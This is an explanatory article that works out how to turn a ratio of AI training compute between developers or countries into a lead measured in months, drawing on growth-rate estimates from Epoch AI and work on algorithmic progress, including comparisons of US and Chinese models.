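# Converting a compute ratio into months of lead

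## How a compute ratio becomes a number of months

A compute ratio is the computing power of one artificial intelligence (AI) developer or country divided by that of another. Writers on AI policy often convert this ratio into a lead in months. Months are easier to use than ratios for practical questions, such as how much of its lead a country would give up by selling chips to a rival or by slowing its own companies with safety rules. The usual method divides the logarithm of the ratio by the logarithm of yearly growth at the frontier, which means the models with the most training compute at a given date. Most of the disagreement is about which growth rate to use, and whether any growth rate is suitable.

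In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander published a conversion in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the United States' total computing power at ten times China's and converted that into a lead of about one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models, where the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation. He did not show his working, but his figures fit a generation that lasts two years and takes ten to a hundred times the compute of the one before. He also did not give a yearly growth rate for compute, which the answer depends on.

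### The formula

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

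A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Epoch AI recommends a growth factor of 4x to 5x for training compute in recent years. If the leader's compute has grown 4x a year, the leader had a quarter of its current compute a year ago and a sixteenth two years ago. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had at some point between one and two years ago.

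A logarithm gives that point. The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce that number. For example, the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes them useful for a quantity that grows by the same factor every year. The natural logarithm, written ln, uses the base e, which is about 2.718.

Write C for the leader's compute today and R for the compute ratio, so that the follower has C / R. Let g be the log growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the growth factor (for 4x a year, g = ln 4 = 1.386). Under steady exponential growth, the leader's compute t years ago was C · e^(−gt). The time lead T is the value of t at which the leader's past compute equals the follower's present compute:

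C · e^(−gT) = C / R

C cancels, so the absolute amounts drop out and only the ratio counts. Turning both sides upside down gives e^(gT) = R, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives gT = ln R. Hence:

**T = ln R / g**

Logarithms in any other base give the same answer, because switching from base e to base b divides both the numerator and the denominator by ln b, and that factor cancels.

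### Ten times the compute at 4x a year

With R = 10 and growth of 4x a year, the lead is ln 10 / ln 4 = 2.303 / 1.386 = 1.66 years, or 19.9 months. As a check, 4 to the power 1.66 is 9.99, which differs from 10 only because of rounding. Base-10 logarithms give the same result, since 1 / 0.602 is also 1.66.

Some people find it easier to count doublings. Ten is 2 raised to the power 3.32, so a tenfold ratio is 3.32 doublings. A quantity that grows 4x a year doubles every six months, so 3.32 doublings take 19.9 months.

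Published growth rates come in all of these units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). At these rates, a tenfold ratio works out to 17.2, 17.3 and 17.1 months respectively. The results differ because the published figures are rounded.

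The releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4 provide a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. The formula converts that ratio into 36.4 months at 4x growth a year and 31.3 months at 5x, and the two releases were a little under 34 months apart. Epoch AI also projected forward from GPT-3 to March 2023 and got 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 4x growth and 3 × 10²⁵ with 5x, which fall on either side of its estimate for GPT-4. This test is weak because both models are among the data behind the growth rates, but it does show that the conversion describes how the compute of the largest models grew over those years.

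The formula also gives a range for the growth rate that Alexander left out. Ten times the compute is worth one year if compute grows 10x a year, and two years if it grows 3.2x a year. Epoch AI's rate for raw training compute, 4x to 5x a year, falls in that range, so it would be enough to justify his figure, though faster rates up to 10x would also fit.

T grows with the logarithm of R, so multiplying the ratio by a given factor always adds the same amount of time. At 4x a year, every doubling adds six months, whether the ratio goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. A hundredfold ratio gives a lead of 39.9 months, twice the lead from a tenfold ratio (arithmetic). Small changes in the ratio barely change the lead, and Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten relies on this. He estimated that safety legislation would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training runs and so cut the American advantage from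 10x to about 9.8x. At 4x a year, that shortens the lead by about five days (arithmetic).

### Looking back and looking forward

The time lead is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a measure of this kind. It models a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 alongside a frontier whose budgets keep growing, and counts the years since a $1,000 budget was state of the art.

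Catch-up time is how long the follower needs, at its own growth rate, to reach the leader's present level. For raw compute it is ln R divided by the follower's log growth rate, so it equals the time lead only when both sides grow equally fast. If the leader's compute grows 4x a year, and the follower has a tenth as much and grows 3x a year, the time lead is 19.9 months and the catch-up time is 25.2 months. When the follower reaches the leader's present level, the leader will have been there 25.2 months earlier, so the time lead will have grown from 19.9 months to 25.2, the same as the catch-up time.

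Reaching the leader's present level is also very different from catching up with a leader that keeps growing. A follower can catch up only if its compute grows faster than the leader's. Even then, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 10.3 years to catch up if its compute grew 5x a year and the leader's grew 4x (arithmetic).

The two measures can also differ when the comparison is about capability. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause agreement between two AI powers and separates "calendar lag", the time since the leader was at the follower's level, from catch-up time, how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. In Gan's main scenario, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. Gan took these illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them.

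The doubling comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower. In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to learn, so the last stretch goes slowly. If u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt, and the follower had been keeping pace until then, the simplified version of the model gives

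catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

When u is near zero the ratio is 1, which matches the result for raw compute when both sides grow equally fast. A ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, which means roughly 80% of the follower's progress came from diffusion. The basic formula has no diffusion term because it treats each side's compute as growing on its own. Readers who see a figure such as "six months behind" therefore need to know which of the two times it refers to, since one is double the other when u is about 3.9.

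### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes steady growth only between the time the leader passed a given level and now, so a slowdown next year would not change the result. If past growth was uneven, the calculation can go back in stages. Suppose the compute ratio is 10, and the leader's compute grew 2x in the most recent year and 4x a year before that. The most recent year accounts for a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 5 takes another 1.16 years at the older rate. The total is 25.9 months, compared with 19.9 months if growth had been 4x a year throughout. In general, T is the number of years over which the leader's log growth adds up to ln R.

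Catch-up times and the number of months a tenfold ratio will represent later both depend on how fast training compute grows, and there are reasons to expect that growth to slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. It argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Developers could make up for this by using more chips, but larger purchases take longer to prepare. Epoch AI puts the lead time at about half a year for buying chips, two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant, and four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Slower growth would make the same ratio represent more time. If growth fell to 2x a year and stayed there, a tenfold ratio would eventually represent 39.9 months (arithmetic).

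The leader also has to be at the frontier, since the growth rate comes from there. A developer that is still catching up increases its compute faster than the frontier does, so using its growth rate gives too short a lead. Epoch AI found this pattern in language models as a group. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but compute for the largest ones grew about 5x a year after they caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. A tenfold ratio works out to 12.3 months at the faster rate and 17.2 months at the slower one.

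Finally, the ratio and the growth rate must describe the same quantity, and this is the easiest assumption to break without noticing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5x a year. Converting a tenfold ratio in chip sales with the growth rate of training compute gives 17.2 months, but using the growth rate of chip sales gives 30.2. The two rates can differ for years because leading companies can take a growing share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world has. Alexander's tenfold ratio covers all the compute two countries own, whereas the 4x to 5x a year describes single training runs, so even the close match between his range and the formula depends on an unstated step from one to the other. AI Futures Project's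 *Why America Wins* forecasts a lead of only three to six months from a fivefold national advantage, on the ground that the compute inside a single project is what matters.

The dates must also match. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) points out that there must be some delay between obtaining compute and deploying a model, if only because training takes time. If the delay is the same for both sides, the lead in deployed models equals the lead in chips, but if the follower takes three months longer, its models are three months further behind than its chips.

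### Where the views divide

All of this counts operations and ignores how well developers use them. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI expresses it as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2x means a developer reaches the same loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Its log growth rate is g + a, where a is the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

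Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same better method. The lead in months can still change, because a year ago the leader had older methods as well as fewer chips. A follower with today's methods and a tenth of the leader's current compute may therefore build a better model than the leader could when it last had that much compute. To estimate how old the follower's compute budget is, people divide by g. To estimate how old its models are, some divide by g + a, if they think the follower has the leader's methods. Others use no growth rate and measure how long the follower takes to match the leader's test scores.

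## The case for dividing by raw training compute growth

Dividing by the growth of raw training compute gives how long ago the leader had the compute budget the follower has now. Anyone with the compute estimates can check this against model release dates.

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Google about 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. The frontier therefore passed Llama's level between those two releases, 7 to 16 months before Meta reached it. If compute grew 4.5x a year from GPT-4 onwards, the frontier reached that level in August 2023, about 11 months before Meta did.

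A developer's lag in capability can be longer or shorter than its lag in compute. In November 2024 Epoch AI published a report that compared open and closed models on benchmark scores and training compute. According to TIME, Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, so Meta was further behind in capability than in compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was further behind in compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, a tenfold ratio equals 17 to 20 months, yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks.

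The main argument for using the raw rate is that it requires few assumptions. A writer who divides by effective compute growth must also estimate how fast algorithms improve, which requires judging which models perform equally well. Raw compute requires only a count of operations, which a writer can calculate by multiplication if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run. The compute ratio and the growth rate then come from the same records and use the same units.

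Growth in training compute can also be broken down into things that companies buy or decide. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x, and the length of training runs 1.53x. These rates multiply to only 3.6x, because different models lack different figures. When Epoch AI multiplied the three figures for each model that had them all, the trend in the products was 4.3x a year, close to its direct estimate of 4.2x for training compute. Both estimates use the same database, so their agreement mainly shows that the data are consistent rather than independently confirming the growth rate.

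The age of a compute budget also matters because, according to Epoch AI, compute is the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. Epoch attributes about two-thirds of the last decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. If the follower's algorithms are as old as its compute budget, the raw rate gives the exact age of its models.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 4x to 5x a year

The 4x to 5x figure comes from a study that Epoch AI published in May 2024. Epoch's database then held compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in its analysis two years earlier. A model counted as notable if, for example, it had a highly cited paper or a state-of-the-art result on a well-known benchmark.

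To isolate the frontier, the researchers kept only the models that were among the ten largest at release. They then plotted the logarithm of compute against release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the log growth rate g. To estimate the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap. They drew many random samples from the list of models, refitted the line to each, and reported the range that holds the middle 90% of the results.

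From 2010 to May 2024, the line for the running top ten models gave compute growth of 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x with any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty. Using Epoch AI's earlier definition of a frontier model changes the rate more. Under that definition, a model was frontier if its compute was well above the average for models released around the same time, which gives 3.7x a year on the same data. A tenfold compute ratio is then worth 21.1 months, compared with 16.6 months using the running top ten (arithmetic).

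A single straight line also fitted the frontier poorly. A line with a bend in about 2018 fitted much better, with growth of 4.2x a year after the bend. Epoch AI suggests that before then researchers were running experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation.

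The rate of 4.2x a year leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two models DeepMind built to play the board game Go. They used most of their training compute to simulate games, and they used so much compute for their time that they raise the trend line before their release and flatten it afterwards. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year. If the trend line is allowed to jump at the break as well as bend, growth after the break is 4.4x a year with the AlphaGo models and 4.8x without them. Depending on these two choices, both defensible either way, a tenfold compute ratio converts to between 17.6 and 23.1 months of lead (arithmetic).

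The table converts a tenfold ratio at the main rates in the study. The months are arithmetic.

| Models and period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Months for a tenfold ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 16.6 (15.9 to 17.4) |
| Frontier since about 2018, without AlphaGo | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 19.3 (17.4 to 21.6) |
| Frontier since about 2018, with AlphaGo | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 23.1 (19.6 to 26.8) |
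| Ten largest language models since mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | 17.2 (13.9 to 24.4) |
| All notable models since February 2022 | 4.4x (1.5x to 11.8x) | 18.6 (11.2 to 68.1) |

The last row covers notable models of every size, so it is not a frontier rate. Its central estimate is close to the others, but because the data cover just over two years, its interval runs from 11 months to more than five and a half years.

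Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x a year because several ways of grouping the data support that range. Training compute grew 4.1x a year across all notable models since 2010. For the largest models of individual companies, it grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta, with wide intervals. These series share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. One test in the study comes closer to a real forecast because it uses only models released before GPT-3. It found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, and the growth that followed fell between those two rates. Someone using them in 2020 to convert a tenfold compute ratio would have calculated a lead of anywhere from 14 to 24 months.

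The choice of growth rate barely matters within the recommended range. A tenfold compute ratio converts to 19.9 months of lead at 4x growth a year, 18.4 months at 4.5x, and 17.2 months at 5x.

### Chinese models and the rest of the world

In January 2025 Epoch AI used nearly the same method to express the gap between two groups of models in years. It divided its database into models with at least one developer based in China and all others. In each group it kept the running top ten by training compute, then narrowed these to language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9x a year for the Chinese models and 4.8x a year for the others. At their own growth rate, the Chinese models would need about two years to reach the level the others had already reached.

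Those two years are the catch-up time for Chinese developers to reach the leader's compute level at the start of 2025. Their growth of 2.9x a year multiplies compute by 8.4 over two years, so the compute ratio at the start of 2025 was about 8.4. The time lead uses the leader's growth rate of 4.8x a year, and ln 8.4 / ln 4.8 is 1.36 years, or about 16 months (arithmetic). Reading the result as "China is two years behind in training compute" would have overstated the lead by about eight months. If both trends held, the lead would reach two years only in January 2027, when Chinese developers reached the leader's early-2025 level and the ratio had grown to 23 (arithmetic).

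The catch-up time is also more sensitive than the time lead to the choice of trend line. Epoch AI chose between several shapes of trend line, and a slightly different selection rule gives a Chinese growth rate of 3.5x a year and a catch-up time of 1.5 years, which is six months shorter. The implied ratio falls to about 6.5, but the time lead falls by only one or two months, to between 14 and 15.5 months depending on the growth rate assumed for the leader (arithmetic). A higher growth rate for the follower shortens the catch-up time directly, but it affects the time lead only through the estimate of the present ratio.

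If training compute grew 2.9x a year in China and 4.8x a year elsewhere, the compute ratio would have grown from 8.4 to about 16 by April 2026, and the time lead from 16 to 21 months (arithmetic). That month, Epoch AI wrote that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, "though not dramatically so". That description fits better with Epoch AI's earlier estimates for the single largest model in each group, which were 3.1x a year for China and 4.2x elsewhere. At those rates, the ratio grows by about a third each year, compared with about two-thirds under the main estimates (arithmetic).

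### How well anyone can count the operations

The raw growth rate avoids assumptions about algorithms only where developers publish enough detail for others to count training operations, and the leading developers mostly do not. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and graded its confidence in each estimate. Nine models had the top grade, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight had no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

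When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Choosing that reference group builds an assumption about algorithmic efficiency into the "raw" compute figure.

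Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. At 4.5x growth a year, an error of that size in a compute ratio shifts the time lead by about six months (log 2.2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.52 years), whatever the ratio is. Such errors affect the estimated growth rate less, because errors in both directions partly cancel across dozens of models.

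Errors that grow over time would not cancel. If algorithms keep improving but the reference curve isn't updated, estimates of newer models' compute will be increasingly too high, and so will the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from scores for this reason. It had estimated the compute of 11 models from scores for its comparison with China, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports that adding them did not noticeably change the result.

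Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, show how uncertain a single model's training compute can be. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times the listed figure for GPT-4.5. Cost and compute need not match exactly, but a gap of that size works out to 16 months of growth at 4.5x a year.

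It is also not always clear which compute to count. The same article notes that a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, which raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. A compute ratio could change several-fold depending on the answer.

### Whether the rate still holds in late 2026

The May 2024 study ended before reasoning models appeared, and developers have since changed how they train models. The published rate is still 5x a year, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At those growth rates, a tenfold compute ratio equals a lead of 15.4 to 19.9 months.

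The 5x-a-year trend may rest mostly on models released before 2026. According to Epoch AI, compute among the five largest models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, which fits a trend running from early 2020 to about the end of 2025. If it had taken until November 2026, the rate would be a little under 4x a year. This is only weak evidence, because the factor of 10,000 is a round number.

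Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series. The drop came from a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset, and post-training, in which the developer trains it further on more specific tasks. Most developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods give the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, this cuts the cost of a training run from $202 million to $22 million.

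OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments and more time than its competitors allowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training.

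The 5x rate follows the largest training runs wherever they take place, so GPT-5 does not refute it. But GPT-5 shows that the best model is not always the largest. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs kept growing 5x a year.

This makes a large difference to the conversion. Suppose that in September 2025 the leader had made one of those state-of-the-art models and the follower had a tenth of its compute. Going back in time, the first factor of 3 takes at least 30 months and the remaining factor of 3.3 takes another nine at 5x a year, for a total of at least 39 months. Using the growth rate of the largest runs, the same tenfold ratio equals 17 months. Both figures are correct about operations, but 39 months would be a poor estimate of how far behind the follower's models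 are, since the leader made most of its progress in that period by other means. The raw rate works best when developers steadily turn more compute into better models, which they did not do in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI expected the older pattern to return. It cited an estimate that developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further scaling would then increase the total. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that shortages of good training data and tasks might slow growth.

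There is little public evidence to test this with. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, but this reflects what labs disclose more than how large their models are. The compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 are informal and lower in quality than those Epoch AI had for GPT-3 or Llama. On the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 Nvidia H100s, running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 2026 model that is "probably Mythos 5".

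If these guesses are right, growth has been at or slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The compute of the largest known run grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Extending the period to Mythos 5 in June 2026 lowers the average to 3.8x–4.0x a year, because growth in the final 11 months was only 2.1x to 2.8x a year. With the slower rate for those 11 months and 4.3x a year before them, a tenfold ratio in June 2026 would be worth 22 to 24 months. That is a few months more than the usual 17 to 20, but it depends on two rough estimates and assumes that nobody had trained anything larger. An undisclosed larger run would shorten the lead.

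Better data may come from estimates of developers' total compute use. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI began estimating how much compute each of five leading developers uses for research, training and serving customers combined. A company's total sets an upper limit on the size of its largest training run, though it does not reveal the actual size.

Forecasts for the next few years range from steady growth to a marked slowdown. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts a 2028 model at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which implies growth of about 3.9x a year from 2026 (arithmetic). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending and finds growth close to the past trend until about 2028, followed by a slowdown. The lowest figure is in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), which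 assumes that frontier training compute grows only about 2.5x a year while expensive memory slows the fall in hardware costs. Nobody has measured that rate at the frontier. If growth fell to that rate and stayed there, a tenfold compute ratio would equal 30 months of lead (arithmetic).

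## The case for dividing by effective compute growth

A developer that trains a model today uses today's methods, even if it has only as much compute as the leader had years ago. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 in 2020. A developer with that much compute was more than five years behind by the raw rate. But gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates from this case that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given MMLU score by 2x to 5x a year.

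People who divide by effective compute growth count better methods as extra compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that when a better method saves money, companies still spend at least as much as before and get a better model. The leader's models therefore improve faster than its compute grows. A follower that uses the same methods benefits too.

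### The formula when both sides have the same algorithms

Write S for the efficiency of today's algorithms relative to a base year. The leader's effective compute is S · C, and a follower with the same algorithms has S · C / R. Going back t years reduces the leader's compute by a factor of e^(gt) and the efficiency of its algorithms by a factor of e^(at). The time lead T is the point at which the leader's past effective compute equals the follower's present effective compute:

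S · C · e^(−(g + a)T) = S · C / R

S and C cancel, and the same steps as for raw compute give:

**T = ln R / (g + a)**

If compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 13.5x a year. A tenfold compute ratio then converts to a lead of ln 10 / ln 13.5 = 0.885 years, or 10.6 months, compared with 18.4 months using compute growth alone.

In this example, the leader had 3.8 times less compute 10.6 months ago than it has now, and its algorithms were 2.6 times less efficient, so its effective compute was ten times lower. The follower now has 2.6 times less compute than the leader had then, and its better algorithms make up exactly that difference. The correction only multiplies the raw figure by g / (g + a), so the corrected lead is 58% of the raw figure for any compute ratio.

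The derivation assumes that the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's, and that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. If the follower's algorithms are older, its models are further behind than the formula implies.

Several recent publications use growth rates of this kind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5x a year for better hardware, 2.5x for larger investment and 3x for better algorithms to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to 10x as a conservative estimate. At that rate, a tenfold compute ratio is worth one year, the lower end of Alexander's range of one to two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 5x a year for compute and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute therefore grows 10x to 30x a year, and a tenfold ratio is worth 8 to 12 months (arithmetic). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*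 (2026) uses an example with 3x a year for each of these two factors when discussing how Anthropic defines a doubling in the rate of progress. That makes 9x a year, so a tenfold ratio is worth 12.6 months (arithmetic).

All of these leads are much shorter than the 17 to 20 months at the raw rate. How much shorter depends on a, which is harder to measure than g.

### Estimating algorithmic progress from a scaling law

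Researchers cannot observe the efficiency of algorithms directly, so they estimate algorithmic progress as the part of the improvement in AI capabilities that growth in compute does not explain. Any error in the compute figures or in the measure of capability therefore ends up in the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity, which they cannot observe directly either. They use the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain.

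In an early attempt in 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. That means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that this method's results depend on the performance level chosen. Early models can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

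Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided choosing a threshold by fitting a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. They started from a standard version in which N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the amount of training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. A, B, α and β are constants.

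The researchers then let the efficiency of both inputs grow over time by replacing N with an effective model size, N · e^(nt), and D with an effective amount of data, D · e^(mt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. If n is positive, a recent model with a given number of parameters performs like a larger model from the reference year. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so algorithms raise effective compute at the rate a = n + m.

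The paper estimates n and m from the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. It compares about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. The preferred version gives an estimate that algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

A doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/d), which gives 2.7x a year for the central estimate, 6.3x for the fast end of the interval and 1.8x for the slow end. The central estimate is the origin of the "3x a year" that many writers use. If compute grows 4.5x a year, a tenfold ratio works out to a lead of 11.1 months at the central estimate, 8.2 at the fast end and 13.2 at the slow end. The fast yearly factor is 3.5 times the slow one, but the lead changes by only five months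 because compute growth, which is the same in all three cases, makes up a large part of the denominator.

The true uncertainty is larger. Developers adopted better algorithms and bought more compute during the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI also reports that a recalculation with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year but left the central estimate unchanged. Across that interval, a tenfold ratio could be worth between 4.9 and 14.5 months (arithmetic).

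The estimate also averages over more than a decade, while a lead of 11 months depends on progress during the last 11 months. Ho and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the total gain to one invention, the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. They caution that their method cannot measure progress reliably over short periods. It also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning methods that developers adopted from late 2024.

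### Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to recent models and practical tasks. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, the method that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as follows:

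capability = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family gives an estimate of k, since Meta trained all the models in each Llama generation in much the same way. Across twelve models from three generations, k averaged 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, to produce the same improvement. The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling about 6x a year, which makes a tenfold ratio worth 8.4 months.

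The choice of model family has a large effect. Llama 2 gives a rate of about 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20x. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also tried other methods on largely the same data. The table shows the results and the lead in months calculated from each, for a tenfold ratio and compute growth of 4.5x a year.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed (range) | Months for a tenfold ratio |
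|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) | 8.4 |
| The same, including distilled models | 5x (2x to 40x) | 8.9 |
| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9x (3x to 40x) | 7.5 |
| k from all models with known compute, most capable models | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) | 11.1 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20x (7x to 40x) | 6.1 |
| Least compute used at a fixed capability | 10x (2x to 400x) | 7.3 |

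The 2.7x rate is probably too low. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The single regression gives the opposite result but has a similar weakness, because it also has to separate two trends that rose together. The last method needs no equation, but it depends on a few models at each level of capability. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. If that one pair were treated as a trend, it would imply an improvement of 5¹²x a year, or more than 200 million-fold. The main estimate of 6x avoids these problems, but it depends on twelve models from one company.

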